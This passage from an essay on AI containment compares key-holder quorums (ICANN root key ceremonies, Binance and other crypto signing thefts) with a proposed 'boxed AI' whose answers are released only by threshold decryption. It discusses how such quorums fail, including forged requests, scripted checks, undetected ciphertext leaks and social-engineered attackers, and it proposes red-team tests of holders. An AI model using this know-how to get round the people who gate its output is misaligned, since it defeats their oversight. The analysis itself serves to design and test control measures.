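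The operators published that key on January 11, 2025, 21 months before they needed it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that computers that update automatically accept a new root key only if the old one has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. Someone who briefly gained control therefore couldn't simply replace the key. ICANN reported that more than 95% of the systems that send it data had adopted the new key before the change.

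ICANN switched to the new key on October 11, 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

ICANN can postpone a ceremony because it prepares signatures months ahead. Operators of a boxed AI could also wait if nobody had promised an answer by a certain date. If their customers expected an answer every afternoon, the holders would be under pressure to approve requests quickly and to make exceptions whenever someone was on holiday.

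### The attempts that nobody hears about

These cases don't show how often quorums fail. Thefts from Ronin, Bybit and Chainflip made the news because they succeeded, while a signer who refuses a suspicious transfer usually has no reason to publicize the refusal and may have good reason to keep it private.

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, gave a rare count of failed attacks after losing $6.34 billion on October 29, 2026, in the largest cryptocurrency theft so far. Binance said in its incident report that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). One success in 58 attempts, or 1.7%, would be a misleading failure rate for a quorum, because Binance could count only the attempts it detected, and they were attacks on the company in general, not requests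 to a quorum.

The attempts were not necessarily independent either, since attackers can learn from a failed attempt whom to approach next. In June, Binance's security team caught an infection on an engineer's computer, replaced the machine and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they used a fake job interview to infect another employee's computer, and from there they reached the system that signed transfers.

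The root key has the opposite problem, because nobody knows whether anyone has seriously tried to misuse it. ICANN has held more than 60 ceremonies with no publicly known misuse. Even if each ceremony had carried a 5% risk of misuse, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 60. Stealing the root key is also a less direct way to make money than emptying a vault, so the ceremonies may have faced fewer determined attacks.

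Some failures are missing from the record too. Customers eventually notice when their money disappears, but if trustees secretly decrypted one person's ballot, that person would probably never find out. Signing quorums may therefore look worse than decryption quorums simply because people can count cryptocurrency thefts.

A box's operators could get better figures by sending their own holders unannounced requests with false fingerprints or forged proofs, using harmless ciphertexts under a practice key. If a quorum refused 100 independent requests in a row, its chance of approving another of the same kind would probably be below 3%. The tests would be weaker evidence about deceptions that nobody had thought to include. Bybit's signers, for example, might well have passed a test in which their screens displayed the request accurately.

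### Where a box differs from a vault

Blockchain thefts leave a public record that investigators can search for clues. Each withdrawal from Chainflip's Ethereum vault carries a number, and among 299,677 signatures since 2023, only the thief's broke the sequence. But the record can be ambiguous. When money left Binance, analysts at the investigation firm Chainalysis first had to decide whether the company was just moving funds between its own wallets, according to The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026).

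Holders who decrypt a copied ciphertext on their own computers leave no such record, and no customer finds an account empty. A box's operators should therefore watch the ciphertexts as closely as the shares. Otherwise, they may not learn of a leak until someone uses the decrypted output.

They also couldn't repair the damage the way an exchange can. Companies and blockchain networks froze about 45% of the money stolen from Binance, and Binance replaced its customers' losses from its own funds within about two weeks. A quorum that is secure enough for an exchange that can replace stolen money may therefore not be secure enough for a boxed AI.

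Chainflip's validators had to stay online to approve a constant stream of transfers, and the attacker reached their shares through those connections. A box, however, might decrypt only a few answers a year, so its holders could keep their shares on disconnected machines in safes and connect them to one another only for the minutes that threshold decryption takes. This would reduce the time available for a remote attack, but a forged request could still arrive during those minutes.

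A signer can check a transfer's amount and destination account, if the screen displays them correctly, but a box's holders may have orders not to read the answer they are releasing. In that case, they can check only whether everyone followed the procedure. Those checks are the same every time, so they are easier to script than a judgment about an unfamiliar transaction. But holders who follow the script perfectly still won't catch a flaw in the release check.
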